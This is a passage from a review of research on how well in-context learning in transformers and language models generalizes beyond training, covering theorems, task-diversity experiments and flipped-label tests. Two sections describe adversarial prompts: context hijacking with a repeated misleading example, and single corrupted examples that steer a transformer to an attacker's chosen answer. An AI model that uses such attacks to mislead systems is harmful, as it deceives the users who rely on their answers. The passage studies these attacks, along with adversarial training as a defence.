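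But at any fixed depth, the model fails at some scale. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that for a model with L layers of the restricted kind and any prompt, there is a scaling factor between 1 and 36L² at which the model's answer is off by at least a quarter. This holds for any weights, so no training data can prevent it. The model fails because it computes a polynomial of limited degree in the scale of the examples. The polynomial starts at zero, because examples scaled down to nothing contain no information, and it can't then stay close to the right answer over a very wide range. For 12 layers, the upper end of the range is 5,184, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that works at every scale a user is likely to try.

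Training may not find such a model. Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that a deep transformer with separate weights in each layer can reach zero training loss and still fail badly after a tiny shift in the covariances. Each additional layer multiplies their lower bound on the test loss by nine. The shift sufficient to cause a substantial error shrinks exponentially with depth.

A two-layer example makes this easier to see. Suppose the training prompts have a curvature of either 1 or 10. The first layer can take a step of size 1, which removes the whole error when the curvature is 1. The second can take a step of 0.1, which does the same when the curvature is 10. Together they multiply the error by

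(1 − λ)(1 − 0.1λ)

where λ is the curvature. The training loss is zero. But on a prompt with a curvature of 5.5, which lies between the two training values, the factor is about −2, so the model doubles the error.

A looped transformer has to use the same step in both layers. The best compromise is 2/11, or about 0.18, which leaves about 67% of the error at either training value after two loops and about 9% after twelve. Separate steps can remove the error at both values completely. With the shared step, though, the error is largest at the two ends of the range, which training has covered, and smaller at every curvature between 1 and 10. Fitting each training value separately causes the large errors between them, and sharing weights prevents the model from doing this.

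Gatmiry and colleagues proved a more general version for looped linear transformers. They assumed that training finds the best weights within a certain range, and that in every direction the training prompts fairly often have a variance close to the largest allowed. The looped model then works on any other mixture of covariances that stay within the training range and slightly below its top. With more loops, the margin needed at the top is smaller.

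This guarantee is useful, but it covers only new combinations of familiar scales. The twelve equal steps in the earlier example are a looped transformer, and they blew up on inputs larger than any in training. The theorem about separate layers is also limited, because it shows that some of the solutions with the lowest training loss are fragile, but not that ordinary training reaches one of them.

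Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice, though mildly. They trained small linear transformers on a few evenly spaced variances between 1 and 8, then tested them on variances up to 0.5 away. The looped models were more robust in every case, especially when training included the fewest variances, and became perfectly robust with more training values. The looped models needed about as many loops as the other models needed layers, so on this task the extra robustness required almost no extra computation.

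Depth can also make a model more robust. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that repeat a correct but misleading example, which is very similar to the query but has the opposite label. Their theory covers linear transformers that take the best possible sequence of gradient steps, and it predicts that deeper models will be harder to mislead because they take smaller steps. They found the same trend in GPT-2. The 12-layer version changed its answer about Rafael Nadal's best sport from tennis to basketball after two repetitions of a sentence saying he is not good at basketball, while the 36-layer version did so after eleven. The larger versions of GPT-2 are also wider, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

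These results are compatible with those of Gatmiry and colleagues. Extra layers help when they divide the same work into smaller steps, and hurt when each specializes in a particular kind of training prompt.

### What softmax and normalization change

The theorems so far all leave out softmax and layer normalization, which rescales the activations at each position to a standard size. Ordinary transformers have both.

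Softmax makes gradient descent harder for a transformer to implement. In tests by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax layer could not match one gradient step. Two attention heads can come close, because subtracting one head's output from the other's removes most of the distortion. Trained models with both softmax and layer normalization, plus some adjustments to the architecture, still resembled gradient descent, but less closely than the linear models did.

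It also changes how a model fails, as a theorem about a single softmax layer shows. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider prompts whose inputs all come from a fixed set of K perpendicular vectors. The layer learns to find the examples whose input is the same as the query and copy their answers. Deng and colleagues then replace the K vectors with a new perpendicular set and calculate the error exactly.

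Small shifts do little damage, but if the new vectors are perpendicular to all the old ones, the layer attends equally to every input in the prompt. It then gives the same average answer whatever the query is, which is no better than guessing. The layer can fail this way even when the new vectors span the same space as the old ones. If the query points in the average direction of the training vectors, the layer again fails to pick out the examples that match it.

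In this failure the prediction stays within the range of the answers in the prompt, because the softmax weights are positive and add up to one, which makes the prediction an average of those answers. Doubling every input would do no harm, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. The comparison scores would be four times as large, which only sharpens the match, and the copied answers would already be on the new scale. So the c² error depends on linear attention and isn't a general property of transformers. But both kinds of layer store something about their training inputs and go wrong when new inputs don't fit it.

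Fine-tuning on the new inputs repairs the softmax layer, but Deng and colleagues found that when the shift was large, it also made the layer worse at its original task. When the shift was small, performance on that task could improve. They found broadly similar patterns in BERT, an older language model, when they rotated its internal activations or tested it on unfamiliar kinds of text. These experiments used BERT as an ordinary classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from a prompt.

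No theorem here covers layer normalization, but it probably makes errors add up from layer to layer instead of multiplying, much as normalizing the updates does in Celo2. Each layer of a GPT-2-style transformer reads a normalized copy of the activations, so an error that has grown tenfold doesn't make the next layer's output ten times larger. That may be why Garg and colleagues' transformer became inaccurate on larger inputs without blowing up. But normalization also removes information about the size of the inputs, which the model needs in order to answer on the right scale and has to recover in some other way.

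### One corrupted example

A prompt whose inputs are on the usual scale can also mislead a model. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that replacing a single example can make a one-layer linear transformer give any answer an attacker wants. The attacker can choose the example's answer while keeping its input ordinary, or choose the input while keeping the answer.

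The reason is that the prediction is an average over the examples, with no limit on how much each one can contribute. Given 40 examples of the rule y = 3x with inputs of 1 and −1, the layer correctly answers 3 for a query of 1. If an attacker replaces one pair with (1, 3883), the answer rises to 100. Because least squares has the same weakness, as Anwar and colleagues point out, this failure is not specific to learned algorithms.

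GPT-2-style transformers are also vulnerable, though this has been shown by experiment, not proved. Changing the input of one example usually brought an eight-layer model close to the attacker's chosen answer, while attacks that changed only the answers generally needed to alter several examples. Anwar and colleagues then trained the models on corrupted prompts, which made them much more resistant. Models trained with three corrupted examples could often withstand seven, and they lost little accuracy on clean prompts, especially when the training attacks had altered the inputs. This improvement required no change to the architecture, which supports the breadth view for this kind of shift.

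The attacks can also be used to compare algorithms, because an attack designed for one model should work on another that learns from a prompt in the same way. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks designed for a single gradient step increased the errors of GPT-2-style transformers but did not push them to the answer the attacker chose. Attacks also transferred poorly between these transformers and least squares. A transformer that matches least squares on ordinary prompts can therefore behave quite differently on unusual ones.

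Even transformers with the same architecture and training procedure can fail on different prompts. Anwar and colleagues trained several from different random starting weights, and all of them did about equally well on ordinary prompts. Attacks transferred well between the small models but poorly between the larger ones, so testing one of the larger models gives only weak evidence about which prompts will break another. The larger models may have learned different algorithms or different versions of the same one, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Both fit the structure view's premise that training leaves open how an algorithm will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

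## Does varied training produce a general algorithm?

Varied training can produce an algorithm that works well outside the range of its training tasks, but in the experiments so far it has worked only on new tasks with the same basic form as the old ones. For example, a transformer trained on linear rules pointing in most directions can learn a rule pointing in any direction, but one trained on straight lines and on waves can't fit a line with a wave added to it.

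"Varied" training can mean many tasks or a wide range of tasks. A training set with 10,000 slopes between 2 and 3 has many tasks from a narrow range, while one with ten slopes between −100 and 100 has few tasks from a wide range. The number of tasks mostly determines whether a model memorizes them or learns from the prompt, while the range has more to do with how broad a set of tasks the resulting algorithm works on.

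### How many tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts generated from a fixed list of linear rules, and varied the length of the list. A model can do well on such prompts in two ways. It can store the list and average the stored rules, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

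ŵ = Σ w_i exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here w_i is the i-th rule on the list, E_i is its total squared error on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. Or the model can ignore the list and use ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimate slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs and y the answers. Ridge regression is the best method for new rules whose weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1.

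The stored list gives the lower training loss because no other rules appear in training. When the list was short, the transformers behaved as if they had memorized it. When it was longer than a certain threshold, they behaved like ridge regression and could learn new rules from the same distribution. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) puts the threshold at thousands of rules for prompts of 16 or 64 examples, and notes that later studies found quite different numbers in other settings.

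Kirsch and colleagues saw a similar switch with images. They made each task from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by multiplying the pixels of every image by one random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. Knowing what a 7 looks like doesn't help with these images, so a model can label them in an unfamiliar task only by learning from the labelled images earlier in the prompt. With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them and didn't improve over the prompt. With more tasks, it improved over the prompt but only on tasks from training, which suggests that it was identifying which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it also improved on new tasks.

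The resulting algorithm worked on other datasets too. A model trained on scrambled digits learned to classify scrambled clothing pictures from the Fashion MNIST dataset as accurately as a model trained on the clothing pictures. The table gives each method's accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples. All the methods except gradient descent were first trained on scrambled digits. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

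| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| VSML, an in-context learner with built-in weight sharing | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Gradient descent, one update per example | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |

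The transformer beat gradient descent on all four datasets, which is good evidence for the breadth view. But VSML, which has more structure built in, beat the transformer on all four. The LSTM did badly despite its varied training. Kirsch and colleagues found that how much memory a network can use while reading the prompt predicted its performance much better than its number of weights did, and an LSTM has far less of this memory than a transformer.

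Training on many tasks was also harder. The loss typically stayed on a plateau for a long time (about 35,000 steps in one run) before dropping sharply. More tasks lengthened the plateau, and some models were still on it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened it. Using the same label order for part of every batch removed it, so a little repetition helped the model learn the general method.

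### How wide a range

In these experiments, the training tasks were scattered over the whole space of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left out part of the space in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their rules have the form y = wᵀx, where w is a vector of ten weights with length 1. Each rule is therefore a point on a sphere, and the angle between two points measures how much the rules differ.

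Goddard and colleagues chose one point on the sphere as the pole and took training rules only from the cap within an angle φ of it. A cap of 15 degrees contains rules that are nearly alike, 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it. They trained twelve ten-layer transformers, one for each cap size from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Every training prompt used a newly drawn rule, about 7.4 million in total, so the models saw many rules even when the cap was small. They then tested each model, with 50 examples per prompt, on narrow bands of rules at increasing distances from the pole.

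Models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well on new rules inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps had a low error that was about the same in every band of the sphere. This change was abrupt, and it came at about 135 degrees instead when Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere's surface and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99%, so the models were extending their method to a small missing region. But Goddard and colleagues found the same threshold in three dimensions, where a cap of 120 degrees covers only 75% of the surface. Some of the missing rules are also very different from any in training, since with a cap of 120 degrees the rule opposite the pole is 60 degrees from the nearest training rule. Models with two, three and ten layers all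 changed at about 120 degrees.

The effect also occurs outside linear regression. When the answers were yes or no instead of numbers, the change came at about 135 degrees. When each task was a small neural network with 12 weights, it came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers sampled the weights. Models trained on linear rules of length 1, drawn from caps of 45 degrees or more, also handled shorter rules perfectly.

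Goddard and colleagues then trained another 480 models to see how range and number interact, using between 4 and 2,048 fixed rules from caps of each size. Some models memorized their rules and failed on all others, some could learn new rules only inside the cap, and some could learn new rules anywhere on the sphere. Neither range nor number was enough alone. Models trained on many rules from a narrow cap learned a method that worked only within that cap, and models trained on a few rules spread over a wide cap memorized them.

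### Why an ideal learner would do worse

A learner that made perfect use of its training would have failed on the missing part of the sphere. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), which gives the probability of each rule before any examples arrive. It then weights each rule by L(w), the probability of the prompt's answers under that rule. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average

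ŵ = ∫ w p(w) L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) L(w) dw

For a learner trained on a cap, p(w) is zero outside the cap. So is p(w)L(w), so no amount of evidence can lead the learner to a rule there. Given many examples, it converges to the closest rule inside the cap.

For inputs of unit variance, using a rule at an angle γ from the right one gives a squared error of 2 − 2cos γ. If the cap is 60 degrees wide and the right rule is 175 degrees from the pole, the closest rule in the cap is 115 degrees away from the right one. The error is then about 2.8, while always answering zero would give an error of 1. With a cap of 120 degrees, the Bayesian learner's error is still about 0.85, while the trained transformer's is low. Transformers trained on caps as narrow as 45 degrees also did noticeably better than the Bayesian learner on these distant rules.

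The Bayesian average has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, so a transformer could match it only by giving up its generality. Raventós and colleagues' result is similar, because ridge regression is not the optimal method for a fixed list of rules. In both cases the general algorithm is slightly worse than optimal on the training problem. This complicates the breadth view, because although variety makes general algorithms more likely, the training objective still slightly favours a specialized one. It is unclear whether better optimization would bring the specialized one back. Azizian and Hasan cite work by Singh and colleagues showing that in-context learning can be transient.

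Specialization also has advantages. Fewer than ten examples can't determine ten weights, and least squares in its usual form (which picks the smallest weights that fit) still has an average error of 0.5 after five examples. A model trained on a cap of 15 degrees can use the rule at the pole, which gives an error of at most 0.07 before the model has read any examples.

Goddard and colleagues found this advantage in practice. On short prompts with rules from inside the cap, the specialized models beat least squares. (The paper puts the limit for specialization at a cap of about 90 degrees in one place and about 120 in another.) On long prompts, the model trained on 15 degrees did worse than least squares even inside its own cap. The models that worked on the whole sphere performed about as well as least squares at every prompt length. The assumption that the rule lies inside the cap lets a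 model learn from very few examples, but it also makes the model fail when the rule lies outside.

This trade-off may help explain the threshold. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees excludes only 6% of the sphere, so knowing that the rule lies inside it hardly improves any prediction, and specializing has little benefit. This would also explain why noise raised the threshold, since each noisy example provides less information and prior knowledge stays useful for longer. But the explanation doesn't fit the results in three dimensions. The same cap excludes 25% of the sphere there, which makes the prior more informative, yet the threshold didn't change.

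### Choosing among known functions

A model can avoid part of the trade-off by learning several specialized methods and choosing between them. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one transformer on a mixture of two kinds of linear rule. One kind used all 20 weights, and in the other all but two were zero. After 16 examples, the model was about as accurate on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone, because a few examples were enough to show which kind the prompt contained. Transformers trained on only one kind did poorly on the other.

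But the models could do little more than choose. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves, with each prompt containing one or the other, and then gave it weighted sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both parts mattered they were erratic and often bore little relation to the examples. A model that had learned a general method for fitting curves should have handled these sums, since it had been trained on both parts.

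They also tested waves with unusual frequencies. Training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately uncommon frequencies, but its predictions broke down at the extremes, even though a few such examples had appeared in training.

### What the training tasks span

For linear rules, there is a theory of which new tasks a model can handle. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied a single linear-attention layer trained on rules that use only some directions of the input space. With long prompts and standard inputs, its prediction for a query x_q approaches

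ŷ = x_qᵀ UUᵀ w

where w is the rule in the prompt. The matrix UUᵀ keeps the part of w that lies in directions used by the training rules, and deletes the rest.

Suppose each input has three coordinates, and every training rule uses either the first or the second, such as y = 3x₁ or y = 2x₂. The layer learns to keep the first two weights of its estimate and to set the third to zero. It answers correctly on the new rule y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, although no training rule combined the two coordinates. If the rule is y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃, it omits the 5x₃ term, so its average squared error is 25, and more examples do not reduce it.

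Kwon and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the new rules come from an r-dimensional space tilted at an angle θ away from the training directions, the error approaches r sin²θ. At 30 degrees, that is a quarter of the error from always answering zero, and at 90 degrees the two errors are equal. The error of a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer matched the formula once it had enough examples, so the limitation does not come from using a single linear layer. Goddard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear rules at right angles to all those in training.

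On this account, much apparent generalization to new tasks is recombination. Kwon and colleagues got the same result with curves. They trained a transformer on prompts that each used a multiple of one of three fixed cosine waves, and it could then learn sums of all three, while a transformer trained on only one of the waves could not.

This result seems to contradict that of Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose transformer failed on the sum of a line and a wave. The results probably differ because Kwon and colleagues used three fixed waves. Any sum of them has only three unknown weights, which ordinary linear regression can find. In Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment, the waves had random frequencies, so the model had to find the frequency and separate the wave from the line at the same time. No fixed set of weights describes that problem. Training on the parts of a task is therefore enough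 only if the learned algorithm can also combine them.

The theory also can't explain why Goddard and colleagues' threshold is at 120 degrees. Even a cap of 15 degrees contains rules that differ slightly in every direction, so together they span the whole space. A single linear-attention layer trained on long enough prompts from that cap should handle every rule, but the ten-layer transformers trained on narrow caps didn't. Deeper models can exploit the shape of the training distribution in ways that a single layer can't, so they have more opportunity to specialize.

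The theory also shows that the training rules affect a linear-attention layer only through how much they vary in each direction on average. Mixing separate groups of tasks therefore has no special benefit beyond the directions the tasks cover. For example, if half the prompts use the first coordinate and half use the second, the layer learns the same solution as it would from rules that always use both, apart from a difference in scale that disappears with long prompts.

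However, separate groups can speed up training if they overlap. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared two overlapping groups of rules with a single group covering the same directions. The shared directions received twice as strong a training signal as the others, so the layer learned them first and the rest soon afterwards, which shortened the long plateau in the loss. There was no gain when the groups shared nothing. Kirsch and colleagues' plateaus grew longer with more tasks, perhaps because their random scrambling left the tasks with little in common that was easy to learn.

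### Rare tasks and impossible ones

Widening the range doesn't require all tasks to be equally common. Azizian and Hasan studied heavy-tailed training distributions, in which most tasks are ordinary but extreme ones turn up more often than in a normal distribution. They proved that for an ideal Bayesian learner, the error on a new task θ* after T examples is at most roughly proportional to

(1/T) log(1/π(θ*))

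plus a smaller term that depends little on the training distribution, where π(θ*) is the density of that task in training. (They measure the error as a distance between the data that the estimated and the true task would produce.) The logarithm makes rare tasks surprisingly cheap. For a task ten standard deviations from the average, log(1/π) is about 51 under a normal distribution. Under a heavy-tailed alternative with the same variance, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 10. The bound then reaches the same level with about a fifth as many examples.

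Heavy tails have a disadvantage when there are few training tasks, because a small sample includes few extreme tasks and those may be unrepresentative. A second theorem gives a weaker guarantee for heavier tails in this case. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression and found both effects. With unlimited tasks, heavier tails gave better results on tasks far from the training average and slightly worse results near it. With few tasks, most of the advantage disappeared.

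They also predicted that a model needs more tasks when each item in a prompt depends strongly on the earlier ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on ordinary tasks for random processes with a long memory, but made almost no difference for those with a shorter memory. Text is full of long-range dependence, so results from independent examples may not transfer directly to language models.

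Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved that some task shifts do little harm. They considered transformers trained to fit curves of several degrees of smoothness. Their bound on the error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is

4R √((χ² + 1) G) + 2B

R is the largest possible size of the true function's values. G is how much worse the transformer does on the training distribution than an ideal Bayesian learner, and B is the ideal learner's error on the new tasks. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more common the new tasks are in testing than in training.

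If all the test tasks come from a subset that made up 1% of training, χ² + 1 equals 100, so G must be one hundred times smaller to keep the same guarantee. Ma and colleagues proved that G can be made as small as necessary if the transformer is large enough, there is enough training data, and training finds the weights that fit the data best. Such a transformer learns smooth functions from fewer examples than rough ones, at the best possible rate, and continues to do so after the shift. In a test, a 24-layer transformer had similar errors with and without a shift.

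But χ² is infinite for tasks that never occur in training, so the theorem does not cover them. Ma and colleagues accept that a model may need fine-tuning in that case. Azizian and Hasan's bound also becomes infinite when π(θ*) is zero, and a sharper version shows that the ideal learner's error then does not shrink to zero as the prompt gets longer. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the training tasks would have to move to become the test tasks. Its bound can cover tasks that were absent from training, but it gets weaker as that distance grows.

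All of this concerns models that come close to the best solution for their training distribution. The transformers trained on wide caps did better on tasks absent from training than the ideal learner could, and no theorem here explains why.

### What variety buys

A model trained on enough tasks can handle new ones drawn from the same distribution. If the training tasks vary widely enough, it can also extend its method to new tasks that share their structure, such as linear rules in directions missing from training. There is no good evidence yet that varied training can teach a model a structure that was absent from the training tasks.

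The transfer from digits to clothing comes closest to showing that varied training produces a general algorithm. But both datasets have ten classes, and in both, images of the same class tend to look alike. A model could do fairly well on either by copying the label of the most similar labelled image. This is a useful general method, and training on digits alone was enough to produce it, but it would not help with a task in which similar images had unrelated labels.

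The breadth view is therefore right that varied training can make a model learn instead of memorize, and its strongest evidence is that transformers sometimes go beyond what their training distribution justifies. The structure view better predicts what happens with functions of a new class, where the models still failed when given more examples. The line-and-wave results also resemble what the weak-analogy view predicts for language models, since the transformer chose well among familiar functions but could do little else.

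The number of training tasks can be a misleading measure of how varied they are. The learned optimizer VeLO was trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they covered a narrow range of network sizes and did not prepare it for very large models. Widening that range would have required repeatedly training models with billions of parameters, which was too expensive.

Celo2 generalized to larger models without being trained on them, partly because normalizing its updates removed much of the difference between small and large networks. A similar change could help the transformer layer whose answers quadruple when its inputs double. Dividing the inputs in each prompt by their typical size, and scaling the answers to match, would keep the inputs close to the size seen in training.

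## Do large language models show the predicted failures?

Language models show some of the failures seen in learned optimizers. On some unfamiliar tasks they stop improving even with more examples, and they can perform worse than methods as simple as nearest neighbour. None of the tests below showed anything like a diverging run. But a wrong answer from a language model is harder to interpret than a rising loss, because the model may have failed in an attempt to learn the rule from the examples, or it may have applied a rule learned in training.

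### Recognizing a task or learning one

Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and then a ninth without a label. A model that already knows how to judge reviews needs the examples only to see that the user wants a one-word verdict. Researchers call this task recognition. In task learning, the model instead works out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. Both lead to the right answer on an ordinary prompt, so researchers change the labels to tell them apart.

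One way to test whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one it already knows is to assign the example labels at random. According to Krishna Kumar's 2025 paper on label meanings, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that this hardly lowers accuracy, which suggests that the models were mostly recognizing tasks. But random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model that can do both could sensibly fall back on what it knows. Flipped labels are a fairer test because they follow a consistent rule. If every good review in the prompt is labeled "negative", a model that learns the rule should reverse its answers.

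Krishna Kumar (2025) tested this in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the sentiment of 90.4% of film-review sentences correctly with no examples, and 92.5% with eight correctly labelled ones. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it gave the true sentiment 47.4% of the time and the flipped one 52.6%, which is close to chance. On a news dataset with four topics, 43.9% of its answers were the true topic, 20.8% followed the altered labels in the prompt, and the rest matched neither.

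Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't change what label words mean to models of this size. Part of the argument rests on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this number is meaningless because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracy results are real evidence, but they come from prompts with at most eight examples, and accuracy had not levelled off by then. On sentiment, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

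Other researchers, however, found in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) that every model they tested learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a text in the prompt. These models included two, with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, that had gained little or nothing from examples in an earlier test.

Prompt length may explain part of the disagreement. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples as evidence that gradually shifts a model from its usual behaviour to another one. On their account, the probability of the new behaviour after N examples has the form

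P(N) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − γN^(1−α)))

Here b measures how strongly the model favours the new behaviour with no examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly extra examples lose their value. If b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the probability of the new behaviour is under 1% with no examples, 10% with eight, 50% with 25 and 95% with 64. A researcher who stopped at eight examples would conclude that the model can't learn the task.

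Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by giving it up to 128 examples of how a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. The model's answers changed slowly at first and then suddenly. An extended version of the formula that also covers direct changes to the model's activations predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. They also tested a sentiment task with permuted labels. If flipped labels generally produce this kind of curve, Krishna Kumar's prompts may have had too few examples to reach the top of it.

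However, a language model's training data contains plenty of text by and about narcissists. On this account, a prompt selects a behaviour that training already supplied, which is closer to recognition than to learning. The account also gives no reason to expect the model to succeed on a rule that training never supplied.

Flipped labels can also show whether the inner procedure is worse than a hand-designed one. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a task in which a model reads a list of movements and says whether they lead back to the starting point. When the researchers swapped "yes" and "no", prompting alone did poorly, fine-tuning the weights did much better, and fine-tuning with examples in the prompt worked especially well. So the same model could represent the reversed rule, but gradient descent found it and learning from the prompt did not, much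 as a learned optimizer can do worse than Adam.

### Separate parts for recognizing and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities inside Llama-3-8B. Using prompts with eight examples from seven text-classification datasets, they gave two scores to every attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. The first score measured how much a head pushed the model towards the possible labels as a group, and the second measured how much it favoured the correct label over the rest.

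They then switched off the top 3% of heads on each score. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The two abilities therefore depend on largely different parts of the model.

It is less clear that the "learning" heads learn anything from the prompt. They attend mainly to the new review and much less to the labels in the examples, so they may simply apply what the model already knows about sentiment. A more convincing test by Yang and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with the arbitrary labels "0" and "1", and switching off the learning heads did about as much damage as before. But this task still requires very little learning, because the model can already tell good reviews from bad ones and only has to find out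 which kind is labeled 0.

The recognition heads were much the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied widely. We might expect the opposite if a language model ran one general learning algorithm on every prompt. But the same algorithm could use different heads to read different kinds of text, so this is only weak evidence against a single general algorithm.

### Do pretrained models use gradient descent?

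Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression prompts, and the transformers learned to take gradient steps. There is much weaker evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn to do this.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that examples in a prompt have the same effect as a certain change to the model's weights. Let a be an attention layer's output for the query without the examples, a + δ its output with them, and W the weight matrix that comes next. The change is

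ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives W(a + δ), exactly what the model computes when it sees the examples. The model never actually adds ΔW to its weights, but its output is the same as if it had. If the examples arrive one at a time, the successive implied weight changes look like steps of gradient descent.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent, so their result doesn't show that language models learn this way. If a step changes the weights by G, we can always invent a loss whose gradient points along −G. Their result also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It matters more whether the invented loss is related to the task. They show that it is for simplified attention with suitable weights, and their experiments used transformers trained on linear functions. We can't tell from either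 what a pretrained language model does.

Shen and colleagues made the main case against gradient descent as the inner algorithm earlier, in 2023. They found that the weights of LLaMA-7B look nothing like the hand-built ones that carry out gradient descent. At LLaMA's size, the hand-built query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones have far fewer. This difference is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its activations fills in the zeros without changing what the network computes. Their stronger evidence is that the same examples changed the model's outputs differently when given as a prompt than when used for fine-tuning.

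Shen and colleagues also shuffled eight news examples into ten orders. The order affected LLaMA's answers more than it affected fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. That result may not apply to newer models or longer prompts. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) gave four later models up to 100 examples and found that shuffling them made only a small difference. This removes an objection to gradient descent as an explanation but isn't evidence for it, since least squares and nearest neighbour also ignore order.

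Which algorithm a model uses may not matter much for robustness, because any learning procedure can fail outside the range it suits. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest counting any case where earlier text usefully improves later predictions as a kind of in-context learning. On that definition, recognition and learning are two ends of a scale. A test of robustness then has to measure how much the prompt can improve a model's predictions when its knowledge from training is little help.

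### Fitting curves to numbers

Lists of numbers are a good test of this because researchers can generate a new curve for every prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model up to 49 input-output pairs as text and asked for the output at a new input. The pairs came from smooth and jagged curves drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions.

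For each kind of curve, they compared the models with two references. The first, Gaussian-process regression, was fitted with knowledge of the kind of curve to expect, so it approximates an ideal learner. The second, nearest neighbour, copies the output of the closest known input. With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and stayed well below those of nearest neighbour. The 14-billion-parameter model was clearly better than the smallest model, but the 32-billion-parameter model was no better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

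Beating nearest neighbour is weak evidence that a model learns from the examples, because a model could match or beat it without using them at all. In the settings that Akata and colleagues report, the curve's values and the noise each have a variance of 0.001, so a model that always answers zero makes errors with a variance of 0.002. Nearest neighbour can't do better than that even if the closest input is almost identical, because the output it copies is also noisy.

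The shape of the learning curves is better evidence. The error fell faster on smooth functions than on jagged ones, as it should if the models were predicting from nearby points. Models that always gave the same answer wouldn't produce that pattern. Kirsch and colleagues require that more examples keep reducing the error on a new task. By that standard, the models seem to be learning, which supports the breadth view.

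All the inputs in Akata and colleagues' experiment lay between 0 and 29, so it doesn't show what happens with much larger numbers, which would be the natural counterpart of the test that small transformers failed. Any failure would probably look different, because a language model receives numbers as text. Writing 300 instead of 30 adds a digit but doesn't make the model's activations ten times larger. Unfamiliar scales could still cause errors if the training text contained few lists of such numbers. Multiplying the experiment's inputs by ten or a hundred would be enough to test this.

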